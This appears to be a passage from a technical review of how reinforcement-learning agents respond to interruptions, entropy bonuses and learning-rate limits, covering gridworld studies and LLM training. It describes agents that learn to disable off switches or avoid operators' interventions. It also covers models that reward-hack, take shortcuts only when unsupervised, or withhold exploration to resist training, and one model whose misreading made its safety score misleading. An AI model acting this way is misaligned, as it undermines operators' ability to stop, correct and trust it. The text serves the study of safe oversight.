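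Many robotics researchers, by contrast, train policies to avoid interventions, on the assumption that a human who steps in has seen something unacceptable (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026). In one simulation in their paper, *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, a supervisor stops a lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. Pronovost and colleagues got it to land by keeping the new policy close to an earlier one that already contained some information about the task.

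### How fast the exploration rate may fall

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa keep the usual condition that exploration fades out, but slowly enough that the agent never stops trying any action. Interruptions make this condition harder to meet. Orseau and Armstrong give two pairs of schedules that satisfy it. In one of them, with n as the number of visits to a state so far,

ε = c / √n and θ = 1 − c′ / √n

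where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The other pair replaces √n with the logarithm of the total number of steps.

The square roots matter in the worst case, when the operator presses the button on every visit. The agent then tries a neglected action only if it ignores the button, explores, and happens to pick that action. With m actions available, the probability is

(1 − θ) × ε × 1/m = c c′ / (m n)

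The sum of 1/n over all visits grows without limit, so the agent never stops trying the action. But the sum grows very slowly. With two actions and both constants set to 1, the agent tries the action about seven times in a million visits. If the operator lets ε fall as 1/n instead, the expected number of tries over unlimited visits is only 1.3. The agent may then never retry an action that looked bad the first time, and the proof no longer applies.

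The operator thus cannot choose ε and the button's reliability independently. Under the logarithmic schedule with both constants at 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of button presses after a million steps. Smaller constants make the button more reliable but slow exploration even further. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues later noted in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that such slow schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may be enough in practice.

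Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent, which learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible, at least on average over time. No real computer could run this agent, but they offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a sufficiently intelligent agent would resist being shut down because this lowers its expected reward. The proof again relies on exploration, with the agent starting bursts of random actions with a probability that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of time.

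### Two cars on a narrow road

Several agents can learn to avoid interruptions together even if each would be safely interruptible alone. In an example from El Mhamdi and colleagues, two self-driving cars follow each other on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both earn rewards for speed and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, while Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Adam does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close, so Bob's car learns to stay close behind him, because it loses less reward by tailgating than it would if Adam braked. Adam still has full control of his brakes, but he will be afraid to use them if the road is covered in snow.

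Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not apply to this case, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other does. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that exploration continue despite the interruptions and that the way each agent updates its estimates not depend on θ. Q-learning agents meet both conditions if each observes the actions of all the others, but not if each observes only its own.

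The paper proves the negative result with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1, and interruptions also force it to play 1. If the first agent plays 0, it then earns a point with probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). When ε = 0.1, this probability is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% when θ = 0.9. The first agent's estimate of the value of playing 0 therefore depends on the second agent's interruption rate.

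The fix is to send every agent a signal whenever the operator interrupts any of them, and to delete the experience from those steps. Deletion is safe in this model because interruptions depend on the current situation and action, not on what follows. If the operator deleted every step that ended in a particular place, the agents would learn that the place is unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and expect them to pose a further difficulty, since a network may adapt too closely to the situations that interruptions push it into.

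### The off switch and the whisky

Leike and colleagues included both interruption and a changed exploration rate in their gridworlds. In the off-switch test, the agent has to pass through a corridor to reach a goal that gives a reward of 50, and each step subtracts 1. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent and holding it there until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables this tile. The direct route yields 42 if the agent gets through and −100 if it does not, for an average of −29. The detour over the button always yields 38.

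A2C, which learns on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, ignored it, as the theory predicts. This required a slight change to Rainbow's code so that, when the interruption overrode the agent's action, the algorithm recorded the action that was carried out instead of the one the agent had proposed.

In the whisky and gold test, the agent's own behaviour changes its exploration rate, ε. A gold coin worth 50 lies at the end of the route, and a flask of whisky worth 5 lies on the way. ε is fixed at 0.2 until the agent drinks the whisky, which raises it to 0.9 for the rest of the episode. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky, and it can avoid the flask by taking a short detour.

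The Q-learning version of Rainbow drank the whisky, while the version with Sarsa's update rule walked around it. After drinking, the agent has an ε of 0.9. With four possible moves, it then takes the best-rated one 32.5% of the time and each of the others 22.5% of the time, so on open ground it gets only one square closer to the gold every ten steps on average. If the gold is five squares away, the agent loses about 50 points on the way instead of 5, which cancels out the gold's value. Sarsa's estimate of the value of drinking includes the points lost to these random moves. Q-learning's estimate is 5 plus the value of walking straight to the gold, because it is calculated as if the agent always took its best-rated action afterwards, even though at this ε it almost never walks straight there.

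The result depends on how many steps of actual reward Rainbow adds up before it falls back on an estimate. Rainbow normally uses several. Leike and colleagues report that with three steps the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky, because the calculation then includes the effects of some of the random moves it makes after drinking. They reduced the number to one to obtain a purely off-policy agent.

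A Q-learning agent's estimates do not depend on ε, which can be useful to an operator because learning gives the agent no reason to resist when the operator raises ε. A Sarsa agent's estimates reflect the lower reward it earns at a high ε, so it would learn to avoid actions that tended to make the operator raise ε, just as it learned to avoid the whisky.

### An agent that relied on its own random moves

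Lowering ε can also break behaviour that an agent has learned. In the friend-or-foe test from Leike and colleagues, the agent chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In one room, a "foe" predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the box the agent is less likely to pick, so the agent can do well only by choosing unpredictably.

Rainbow can choose at random only through ε. It learned to walk upwards into the wall and keep bumping into it until a random move took it left or right. This worked reasonably well while ε was high but failed by the end of training, when ε had fallen to 0.01. At that rate, a random sideways move comes about once in 200 steps, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. If one such move is enough to reach a box, the agent reaches neither box in about 60% of episodes. A2C, whose policy assigns probabilities to actions, learned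 to randomise by itself and solved the room almost perfectly.

The claim that Q-learning's estimates do not depend on ε assumes that the agent can observe everything that affects its reward. Here the agent could not observe the foe's record of the agent's past choices, so the result does not contradict the claim. The operator would have had little warning, since lowering ε normally makes a trained agent more reliable.

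### One model for every kind of override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, bring interruptions and whisky into a single framework, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one element to the usual states, actions and rewards:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without an override, it equals π(a | s). Under the interruption scheme, it is the formula for INT(π) above. After the agent drinks the whisky, it is a mixture of 10% of the agent's policy and 90% random moves. Action filters, damaged motors and errors from compressing a network fit the same form. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drones, still describes this line of research as the closest formal match to the overrides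 it studies.

An agent can get around an override in two ways. It can steer towards states where the override matters less, for example by disabling an off switch. Or it can adjust its policy to avoid triggering the override, for example by choosing actions that a filter lets through. Whether an agent learns to do either depends on the objective its algorithm optimises, and Langlois and Everitt analyse four such objectives.

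Evolution strategies try out many policies and keep those with the highest total reward. That total reflects every override, so they can learn both kinds of avoidance. Q-learning's objective does not contain P_A, so its solution is the best policy for a world without overrides. Sarsa's response to overrides depends on where its update gets the next action. "Virtual Sarsa" draws it from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does, and ignores overrides as Q-learning does. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that was carried out. It accounts for overrides in later steps but not in the current one, so it can learn to avoid states where overrides happen but not to adjust its immediate choice.

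Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between their agents to whether each learned off-policy or on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns on-policy but still ignores overrides.

Langlois and Everitt then trained all four algorithms on the off-switch test and on a smaller version of whisky and gold, in which the random moves after drinking tended to lead away from the goal:

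| Algorithm | Overrides it takes into account | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | none | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | none | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | those in later steps | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | all | yes | no |

Every algorithm that leaves the off switch alone also drinks the whisky. An operator's interruption and the agent's intoxication both make the executed action differ from the chosen one, and an algorithm either learns from such differences or does not. The result for Virtual Sarsa on the off switch is the least certain, because individual runs switched between strategies, which the researchers attribute to their fixed learning rate.

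*Discovering Agents* (2022), which redraws the model as a causal graph, notes that an agent that ignores what it knows about overrides is in general suboptimal, because it gives up reward. Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers can exploit this disregard for overrides to make agents easier to control.

They partly resolve the dilemma by choosing, for each kind of override, which action the software records. If it records the executed action, Q-learning ignores the override, which is right for the off switch. If it records the action the agent proposed, the agent treats the override as a property of the world. An agent that has drunk whisky then learns that "right" often takes it somewhere else, and it can learn to avoid the flask. Leike and colleagues made this kind of choice when they changed Rainbow's code.

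This works only for overrides that depend on what the agent proposes in the current state. It does not work if, for example, an overseer inspects the whole policy before letting the agent proceed. The designer also has to decide in advance which overrides the agent should learn from, so whether it learns from an unforeseen kind of damage depends on how the software happens to treat it.

The convergence proofs again require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and here even a high ε does not guarantee this, because the override may block what the agent tries. In the cliff grid, for example, the action filter never lets the agent step off the cliff, so if the software records executed actions, the table entry for that step never changes. If the table starts at zero, that entry stays there while the entries for all other moves turn negative, since every step loses a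 point. The agent then rates stepping off the cliff as its best move and will do it as soon as the operator removes the filter.

### Language-model agents in the same grids

Language-model agents have no table of values and usually no ε, but they can face the same choices. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave text versions of the gridworlds to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The whisky became an "item" worth 5 points, and the description did not mention that taking it would randomise 90% of later actions. The models' weights stayed frozen. Some agents worked from a fixed prompt, while others reviewed their last three episodes after each round and rewrote their own instructions.

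Agents with a fixed prompt took the item every time and earned about 1 point, compared with 44 for the detour. Asking them to reason step by step made no difference. Agents that reviewed their episodes avoided the item after one round, even when the reward was their only feedback. Like Sarsa, they learned from what happened to them, but they needed only a handful of episodes instead of hundreds of thousands of steps.

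When the reward was the only feedback, the Claude agent that avoided the whisky also disabled the off-switch by stepping on the button, the same combination as for Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies. It got both tests right only when Gallego added a warning after each dangerous step, including any step onto the button. The warnings came from a hidden safety score, so the operator had in effect already decided that the button was off limits. Gemini's off-switch results varied too much to show a clear pattern, and the whole experiment was small, with three repetitions per condition.

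In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models with no chance to learn and even less explanation. All four did well on whisky and gold. But GPT-5-mini averaged 47.9 points, above the stated maximum of about 45, and an agent moving mostly at random could hardly score that high, so it is unclear whether the whisky had its full effect in this version. On the off switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that it had picked the object up. An operator who saw only the score would have thought the model had accepted interruption.

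### Where the theorems stop

Little of the theory carries over to the training of large models. The proofs assume a finite number of states, each of which the agent visits repeatedly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token texts, so a language model sees almost every state at most once. No schedule for ε or for the sampling temperature can change that. The proofs also assume a table in which each update changes one entry. In a neural network, an update after one situation also changes behaviour in others, which is how the model handles texts it has never seen. Rainbow's indifference to the off switch shows that a neural network can be indifferent to interruption, but that network had two layers of 100 units and the grid was no larger than ten by ten.

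The learning rule also differs, since developers mostly train language models with methods that adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. A2C, which pressed the button, is one of them. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, from which many of these methods derive, on a small problem with overridden actions. It behaved differently from all four algorithms in their analysis, and they left a precise account of its behavior to future work.

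Current guidance for AI agents relies on engineering instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. In the off-switch test, this would mean removing the button from the grid.

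It would not have helped with the warehouse robot, which never tampered with anything and just stayed where nobody needed to stop it. A language-model agent could learn the same habit from its training records. If an operator stops a coding agent whenever it touches a live database, and the training process later scores each stopped run as zero, training makes whatever led up to the stop less likely. The agent may become more cautious about live databases, or it may stop announcing such steps in advance, and the operator relied on those announcements to know when to intervene.

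## Entropy bonuses in the training of language models

Operators often use an entropy bonus, weighted by a coefficient β, to keep a language model's answers varied. A short formula gives the bonus's effect on a single choice, but its effect on a whole training run is much harder to predict.

### What β does to a single choice

For one choice between several actions, the training algorithm maximises

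J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) + β H(π)

where r(a) is the reward for action a, π(a) its probability and H(π) the entropy. Without the bonus, the best policy puts all its probability on the action with the highest reward. With the bonus, the best policy is the one where shifting a little probability from one action to another no longer changes J. This happens when r(a) − β log π(a) is the same for every action, which gives

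π(a) = exp(r(a)/β) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/β)

The ratio between two probabilities therefore depends only on the difference in reward divided by β.

Suppose a model can give either a good answer or a harmful one. If the reward function is correct, the harmful answer pays 1 less than the good one. If the reward function is faulty, it pays 1 more. The formula gives these probabilities for the harmful answer:

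| β | Harmful answer pays 1 less | Harmful answer pays 1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

With a correct reward, the operator can make the harmful answer as rare as they like by lowering β, but cannot make it impossible. At a β of 0.1, a system that gives a million answers a day would still give about 45 harmful ones. With the faulty reward, lowering β makes the harmful answer more likely, and no β brings its probability below one half. If the model had more harmless answers to choose from, a high β could bring that probability below one half, but the harmful answer would remain the most likely single answer.

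β thus determines how strictly the model follows the reward. An operator can use it to correct too much or too little randomness, but has to change the reward itself to correct a wrong ranking of the answers.

Many developers also penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) uses the solution to this penalised training problem, in which each answer's probability is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled, where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times and a faulty reward scores that answer 1 point higher than the others, the trained model gives it 0.27% of the time at a β of 1 and 96% of the time at a β of 0.1. A strong penalty therefore offers some protection against a faulty reward if the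 starting model behaves well. It also limits improvement, so some developers have dropped the penalty.

### How entropy collapses

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model answers the same question several times, and a program scores the answers. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. If six of eight answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

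This procedure tends to reduce entropy, and the reduction reinforces itself. Training raises the probability of tokens that led to success, which concentrates the model's choices. Its answers to the same question then become more alike and receive similar rewards, so the advantages shrink and learning stalls. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recorded this in a model that learned to answer questions by searching for information. Its average entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. If every token were a choice between two candidates, the model would have gone from picking the less likely one about once in 20 tokens to about once in 75. The run did not crash, and Verma warns that a run in this state can look healthy while further training only narrows the model's choices.

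Cui, Zhang and colleagues published a widely cited analysis of entropy collapse in 2025. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation page for their code, gives the relationship they observed between performance R and entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b come from fitting the formula to a training run. Suppose a model scores 45% when its entropy is 0.6 and 60% when it is 0.3. These two points give about 0.32 for a and 1.03 for b. The formula then predicts a maximum score of about 71%, reached when entropy falls to zero. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* derives an approximate version of the same relationship, but only under special assumptions, including that the model is fully trained and always earns the maximum reward.

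The theory explains the decline with a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. In the version by Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, the change in entropy after an update is roughly proportional to

− E[ A(a) · L(a) · π(a) ]

where E is the average over the actions the model samples, A(a) is the advantage of action a, and L(a) is the logarithm of its probability minus the average of that logarithm. If the model already favours the actions that turn out well, the average is positive and entropy falls.

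When a model picks one token 90% of the time and a rival 10% of the time, the entropy of the choice is 0.33 nats. If the more likely token leads to correct answers and training raises its probability to 95%, entropy falls to 0.20. If the rival is better and training raises its probability to 20%, entropy rises to 0.50. It keeps rising until the two tokens are equally likely, then falls as the rival becomes more likely still. Even reinforcing a rare good answer therefore raises entropy only for a while. Since a capable model's most likely answers are usually better than its rare ones, most updates lower entropy from the start.

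Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, estimated how individual token updates affected entropy in a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Entropy fell sharply from about 0.25 within the first 50 steps and soon approached zero. In those 50 steps, the updates that lowered entropy clearly outweighed those that raised it. Petrenko and colleagues found that GRPO reduced a model's entropy by nearly 90%, while an algorithm that used each batch of answers for only one update reduced it considerably less.

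The covariance is less reliable as a forecast. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that it correlated only weakly with the measured change in entropy at each step. The paper suggests that the derivation assumes a simpler update method than the ones developers use. Results also differ for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the remedies that Cui and colleagues based on their theory, which limit updates from the tokens with the highest covariance. In their own tests, KL-Cov raised the average score on mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, retrained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a different set-up and found that KL-Cov scored 39.3, below plain GRPO's 41.2.

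Entropy collapse matters for oversight because operators often correct a model by training it further. Petrenko and colleagues trained models in sequence, in either order, on competition mathematics and AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. Models that had lost their entropy on the first task did significantly worse on the second than models that had kept it. If an operator lets entropy collapse, later corrections may therefore have less effect.

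### Drift towards noise

Raising β counteracts the collapse but can make the model's choices too random. A robot at a junction has a handful of actions, while Qwen2.5-7B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 152,064. According to Hu and colleagues, on average fewer than five of these tokens have a probability above one in a million. The bonus shifts probability from these few to the many tokens that make no sense in context.

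In the formula for a single choice, the effect of β depends heavily on the number of alternatives. Suppose the right token is worth 1 more than any other and β is 0.1. With one alternative, the model picks the right token 99.995% of the time, but with 152,063 alternatives it does so only 13% of the time. Lowering β to 0.05 raises the 13% to 99.97%, but an answer of 4,000 tokens would still have about a 71% chance of containing at least one wrong token, and later steps in a long derivation build on such errors. In practice, the reward usually arrives only at the end and depends on thousands of tokens, so each token is worth much less than 1 and the highest tolerable β is even lower.

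Hu and colleagues observed unstable training at a β of 0.05 and showed how a bonus can drive a model towards maximum entropy, where every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The maximum for this vocabulary is 11.9, more than 60 times the starting entropy of Verma's search agent.

Verma tried a fixed bonus in two further versions of that agent and found no value that prevented both collapse and noise, because the pressure that lowers entropy varies during training while β stays the same.

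The right β also depends on the training data. *Magistral* (2025), a report by the French company Mistral on its model of the same name, describes a test on a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. In that test, entropy fell despite the bonus when the data contained only mathematics problems, but rose excessively with the same β when the data also included programming problems.

The developers of Magistral got better results by adjusting the clipping limits instead. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability any further once it has changed by a set fraction, such as 20%. Its main purpose is to keep updates small, but it also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, with random rewards and under stated conditions, the limit on decreases in probability raises entropy and the limit on increases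 lowers it. Raising the upper limit kept Magistral's test model exploring on the mathematics problems and allowed entropy to fall on the mixed problems.

The number format also affects entropy. Petrenko and colleagues found that the way a common 16-bit format rounds probabilities makes the upper clipping limit take effect too early. After they corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose rapidly in a run where it had previously collapsed. An operator who controls β does not control the model's entropy if the clipping limits and number formats are left to an engineering team.

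### Letting an algorithm adjust the coefficient

Instead of choosing β, the operator can choose the entropy they want and let an algorithm adjust β to reach it. β then becomes a meta-parameter. The idea comes from soft actor-critic, an algorithm that Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018 and used mainly for robot control. They call the coefficient a temperature, although it is not the sampling temperature of a language model. In simplified form, the adjustment is

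β ← max(0, β + κ (H_target − H))

This mechanism is the same as the one that adjusts the harm penalty λ in constrained reinforcement learning, with κ again as the step size, but here the operator sets a target entropy instead of a limit on harm. Some agents also tune such coefficients by their effect on later performance.

REPO, the method of Petrenko and colleagues, uses the model's entropy in the first round of training as its target. In each later round, it doubles its entropy coefficient if entropy is below the target and halves it if entropy is above. The coefficient starts at 0.001 and is capped at 0.05 in the main variant, so it reaches the cap after six consecutive rounds below target. If entropy stays too high, the coefficient changes sign and pushes entropy down. REPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than plain GRPO on mathematics and AppWorld. The operator does not have to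 choose a target, but the starting entropy may not be the best level for the whole run.

In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present Entrocraft, a method that has no β and lets the operator set a schedule for entropy over the entire run. They prove that, for sufficiently confident models, learning from better-than-average answers lowers entropy and learning from worse-than-average answers raises it. When entropy drops below the scheduled range, Entrocraft therefore discards the better answers and trains only on the worse ones. When entropy is too high, it does the reverse.

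This works less well as the model improves. If seven of eight answers are correct and entropy is too low, the model can learn only from the wrong answer. With a constant entropy target of 0.5, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples. When the target range fell steadily from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, the model was still improving after 400,000 samples. In a shorter comparison on three mathematics benchmarks, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 47.2% with plain GRPO, 47.0% with an ordinary entropy bonus and 53.5% with Entrocraft.

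Position-aware entropy calibration (PAEC) addresses the problem of the large vocabulary. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PAEC* that many tokens in a long answer are formatting or connecting words, where extra randomness serves no purpose. Their method considers only the most probable tokens at each position. It gives most weight to positions where these tokens have similar probabilities, especially where the top two are close. If the weighted average entropy falls below a set fraction of its initial level, a penalty pushes it back up.

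With a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, PAEC scored 41.6 by majority vote among several answers to each question, compared with 35.5 for plain GRPO and 38.7 for a method that only adapts the coefficient. For single answers, the two adaptive methods scored nearly the same, at 32.7 and 32.4. Yang, Liu and colleagues also prevent training from changing the position weights directly, because the model could otherwise improve its training score by changing which positions count instead of exploring more.

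With these methods, an operator can predict the model's entropy much better than with a fixed β, but the model's performance remains uncertain, so the operator also needs to monitor its answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that their scores did not follow their entropy. One method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 77.2% for the best method. A model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on the same test between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final result in the required format.

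### Rolling back a collapsed run

Once entropy has collapsed, raising β may be too late, because the model has already learned narrow habits. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead return to an earlier version of the model. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions on the web using text and images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. Collecting the answers for one training step took up to 36 minutes, so a stalled run wasted a lot of time.

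Their procedure triggers when two things happen together over several consecutive checks: average entropy drops by more than a set amount, and the average score for correct answers barely changes. The second condition is necessary because entropy should fall while a model is still improving. The software then takes these steps:

1. It restores the model's weights from the last checkpoint before the collapse, along with the internal state of the update algorithm.
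2. It raises the entropy coefficient to 0.005.
3. It lowers the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015.
4. It resumes training until the reward reaches a new plateau.

In the reported run, training resumed from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, and by step 25 the agent did better on a validation test than the original run had. The researchers changed β and the learning rate together in a single run, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They argue against applying the bonus from the start because the model explores enough early in training and extra randomness would interfere with learning.

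Of the methods here, restoring a checkpoint comes closest to making a change reversible, because it removes everything the model has learned since. It also removes anything useful the model learned in that time, and it works only if the operator saved a checkpoint early enough.

The trigger also depends on the reward. Suppose a model finds a flaw in its reward function and its choices narrow as it exploits the flaw. Its score keeps rising, so the software does not intervene. If the score later levels off, the software may roll the model back and encourage it to explore, but the flaw remains and the model can find it again.

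### Does more exploration expose more flaws in the reward?

In principle, exploration makes a model more likely to come across such a flaw. Suppose an exploit appears in one answer in a million, and training uses 512 answers per step for 1,000 steps. The chance of finding it at least once is 40%. If more exploration makes the exploit ten times as likely in each answer, the chance rises to 99%. The same arithmetic applies to rare good solutions, and an algorithm that receives only the reward cannot distinguish them from exploits.

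Experiments by Çağatan and Zhao suggest that capable models may need very little exploration to find a flaw. The researchers tested finished models on text versions of the safety gridworlds and also trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the tasks. In the boat race, the agent should complete laps around a track, but it is rewarded for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth on a single tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, they earned about 22 points of reward but scored close to zero on a hidden measure of actual progress. Completing laps would have earned about 50 on both.

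The models therefore settled on an exploit that earned less reward than racing as intended. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. The models could read the map and go straight to the nearest reward, so they never tried a full lap and training had nothing better to reinforce. In this case, more exploration of the right kind could have helped both the model and the operator.

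In the absent-supervisor task, by contrast, the exploit earns more reward than the safe behaviour, because the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model took the shortcut when unsupervised, reaching a reward of about 40 but a hidden safety score of only about 25. Instructions to consider unexplored regions delayed this behaviour but did not prevent it. This is the faulty-reward case from the table above, and a model that explored every route would still earn more reward by taking the shortcut.

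Çağatan and Zhao also tried an entropy bonus. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models learned the same exploits as they did without the bonus. With 0.1, their output became incoherent and their reward fluctuated at large negative values. Çağatan and Zhao think a bonus on individual tokens encourages the wrong kind of variety, because completing a lap requires following a different plan for many moves, and slightly changing the wording at each move does not produce such a plan.

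Testing two coefficients in small grids does not show whether exploration would uncover rarer flaws in a larger setting, such as a large programming environment. The Road Runner agent that got past its human-trained Blocker needed millions of frames of random play to find the gap. A language model that recognises an obvious loophole may need only a few attempts, and keeping β low would then give the operator little protection.

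### The model produces its own samples

Reinforcement learning can reinforce an answer only if the model sometimes gives it. Suppose a desired answer has a probability of one in 100,000 and training samples 16 answers to each question. The desired answer would then appear in about one of every 6,000 groups of 16. A higher β can make it more likely, but also makes all the other rare answers more likely.

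The operator depends on the model to produce the evidence that training uses. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) showed that researchers can make language models withhold exploration and so resist reinforcement learning. Average entropy is an incomplete safeguard against this because it measures how varied the tokens are, not whether the answers include the behaviour the operator wants to reinforce.

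Operators can avoid relying on the model's own samples by supplying the answers themselves. Tang and colleagues, for example, trained their research agent on about 27,000 demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning. A model trained on demonstrations imitates text that someone else has chosen, so it can learn from answers that do not appear among its own samples. How strongly each demonstration changes the model then depends on the learning rate.

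## Learning rates, frozen weights and limits on change

An operator can lower an agent's learning rate to slow unwanted change, but this slows useful learning too. Setting the rate to zero stops learning. Other methods limit how much the agent can change without changing the learning rate.

### A running average

The update rules for the parcel robot's table compute a running average. With a learning rate of α, the old estimate has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ after n updates. This weight falls to half after about 7 updates when α is 0.1, and after about 69 when α is 0.01.

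Suppose an entry correctly stands at 10. Then a faulty sensor reports a reward of 0 for 20 updates before somebody repairs it.

| Learning rate | Estimate when the repair comes | Further updates until the estimate is above 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 1.2 | 21 |
| 0.01 throughout | 8.2 | 60 |
| 0.1 during the fault, 0.01 afterwards | 1.2 | 217 |

A low learning rate limits the damage from a fault but also slows the repair. In the last row, the operator notices the fault late and lowers the rate as a precaution, which mostly preserves the bad lesson. The learning rate therefore fails the test of precision. The operator could use a high rate for corrections and a low one for everything else, but that requires knowing which experiences are sound, and an operator who knows that can discard the others.

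Language models also learn by a running average. Developers usually train them with AdamW, an optimiser, which turns measured errors into changes of the weights. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) shows that the resulting weights are an average of past updates. The averaging rate is the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay, a setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay. At that value and a constant learning rate of 0.00002, the old weights' share of the average would take about 350,000 steps to halve, and would still be 99.96% after 200 steps. Behaviour can change much faster. In experiments described below, 200 steps at this learning rate made models comply with many harmful requests that they had previously refused.

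### Frozen weights

Setting the learning rate to zero freezes the weights, which is the strictest limit the learning rate can place on change. The weights in use remain the ones that passed testing. The operator can also copy them to many servers, check that the copies are identical and restore them after a failure.

Much of current safety practice depends on models staying fixed after release. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that developers test a model before release and publish the results, which may no longer hold if the model keeps changing. Current tests are too expensive to repeat continually, and a model that keeps learning might adapt to repeated tests.

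Freezing a model's weights prevents it from learning corrections as well as bad behavior. An operator who finds a fault in a frozen model has to unfreeze it or work around the fault, for example by filtering its answers.

Frozen weights also do not guarantee unchanged behaviour, because a language model's answers depend on the text it receives as well as on its weights. Chan lists several ways a system can take in new information without changing its weights, including examples in the prompt, document search and a text memory that the system can rewrite. What a model learns from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends, but a text memory persists. Gallego's agents had frozen weights but still learned to avoid the whisky after one round by rewriting their own instructions.

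Connecting a tested model to a tool such as a payment system also lets it do things the test never covered. Restoring last month's weights but keeping this month's memory file and tools restores only part of the system. An operator who wants the system to stay fixed has to save and freeze the weights, memory file and tools together.

### Nominal and effective rates

A nonzero learning rate in the configuration file is only nominal. Optimisers such as Adam, AdamW and RMSProp divide each step by the recent typical size of the gradient (the measured slope of the error). If the gradient is steady, each step is roughly the learning rate, whether the gradient is 0.001 or 1,000. An operator who divides the whole training objective by ten to weaken its effect therefore changes almost nothing.

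The size of the weights matters too. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. Doubling all the weights that feed into such a layer leaves its output unchanged, but it makes those weights harder to change. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, define an effective learning rate that takes this into account:

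- for plain gradient steps, η / ‖θ‖²
- for steps with a normalised gradient, η / ‖θ‖

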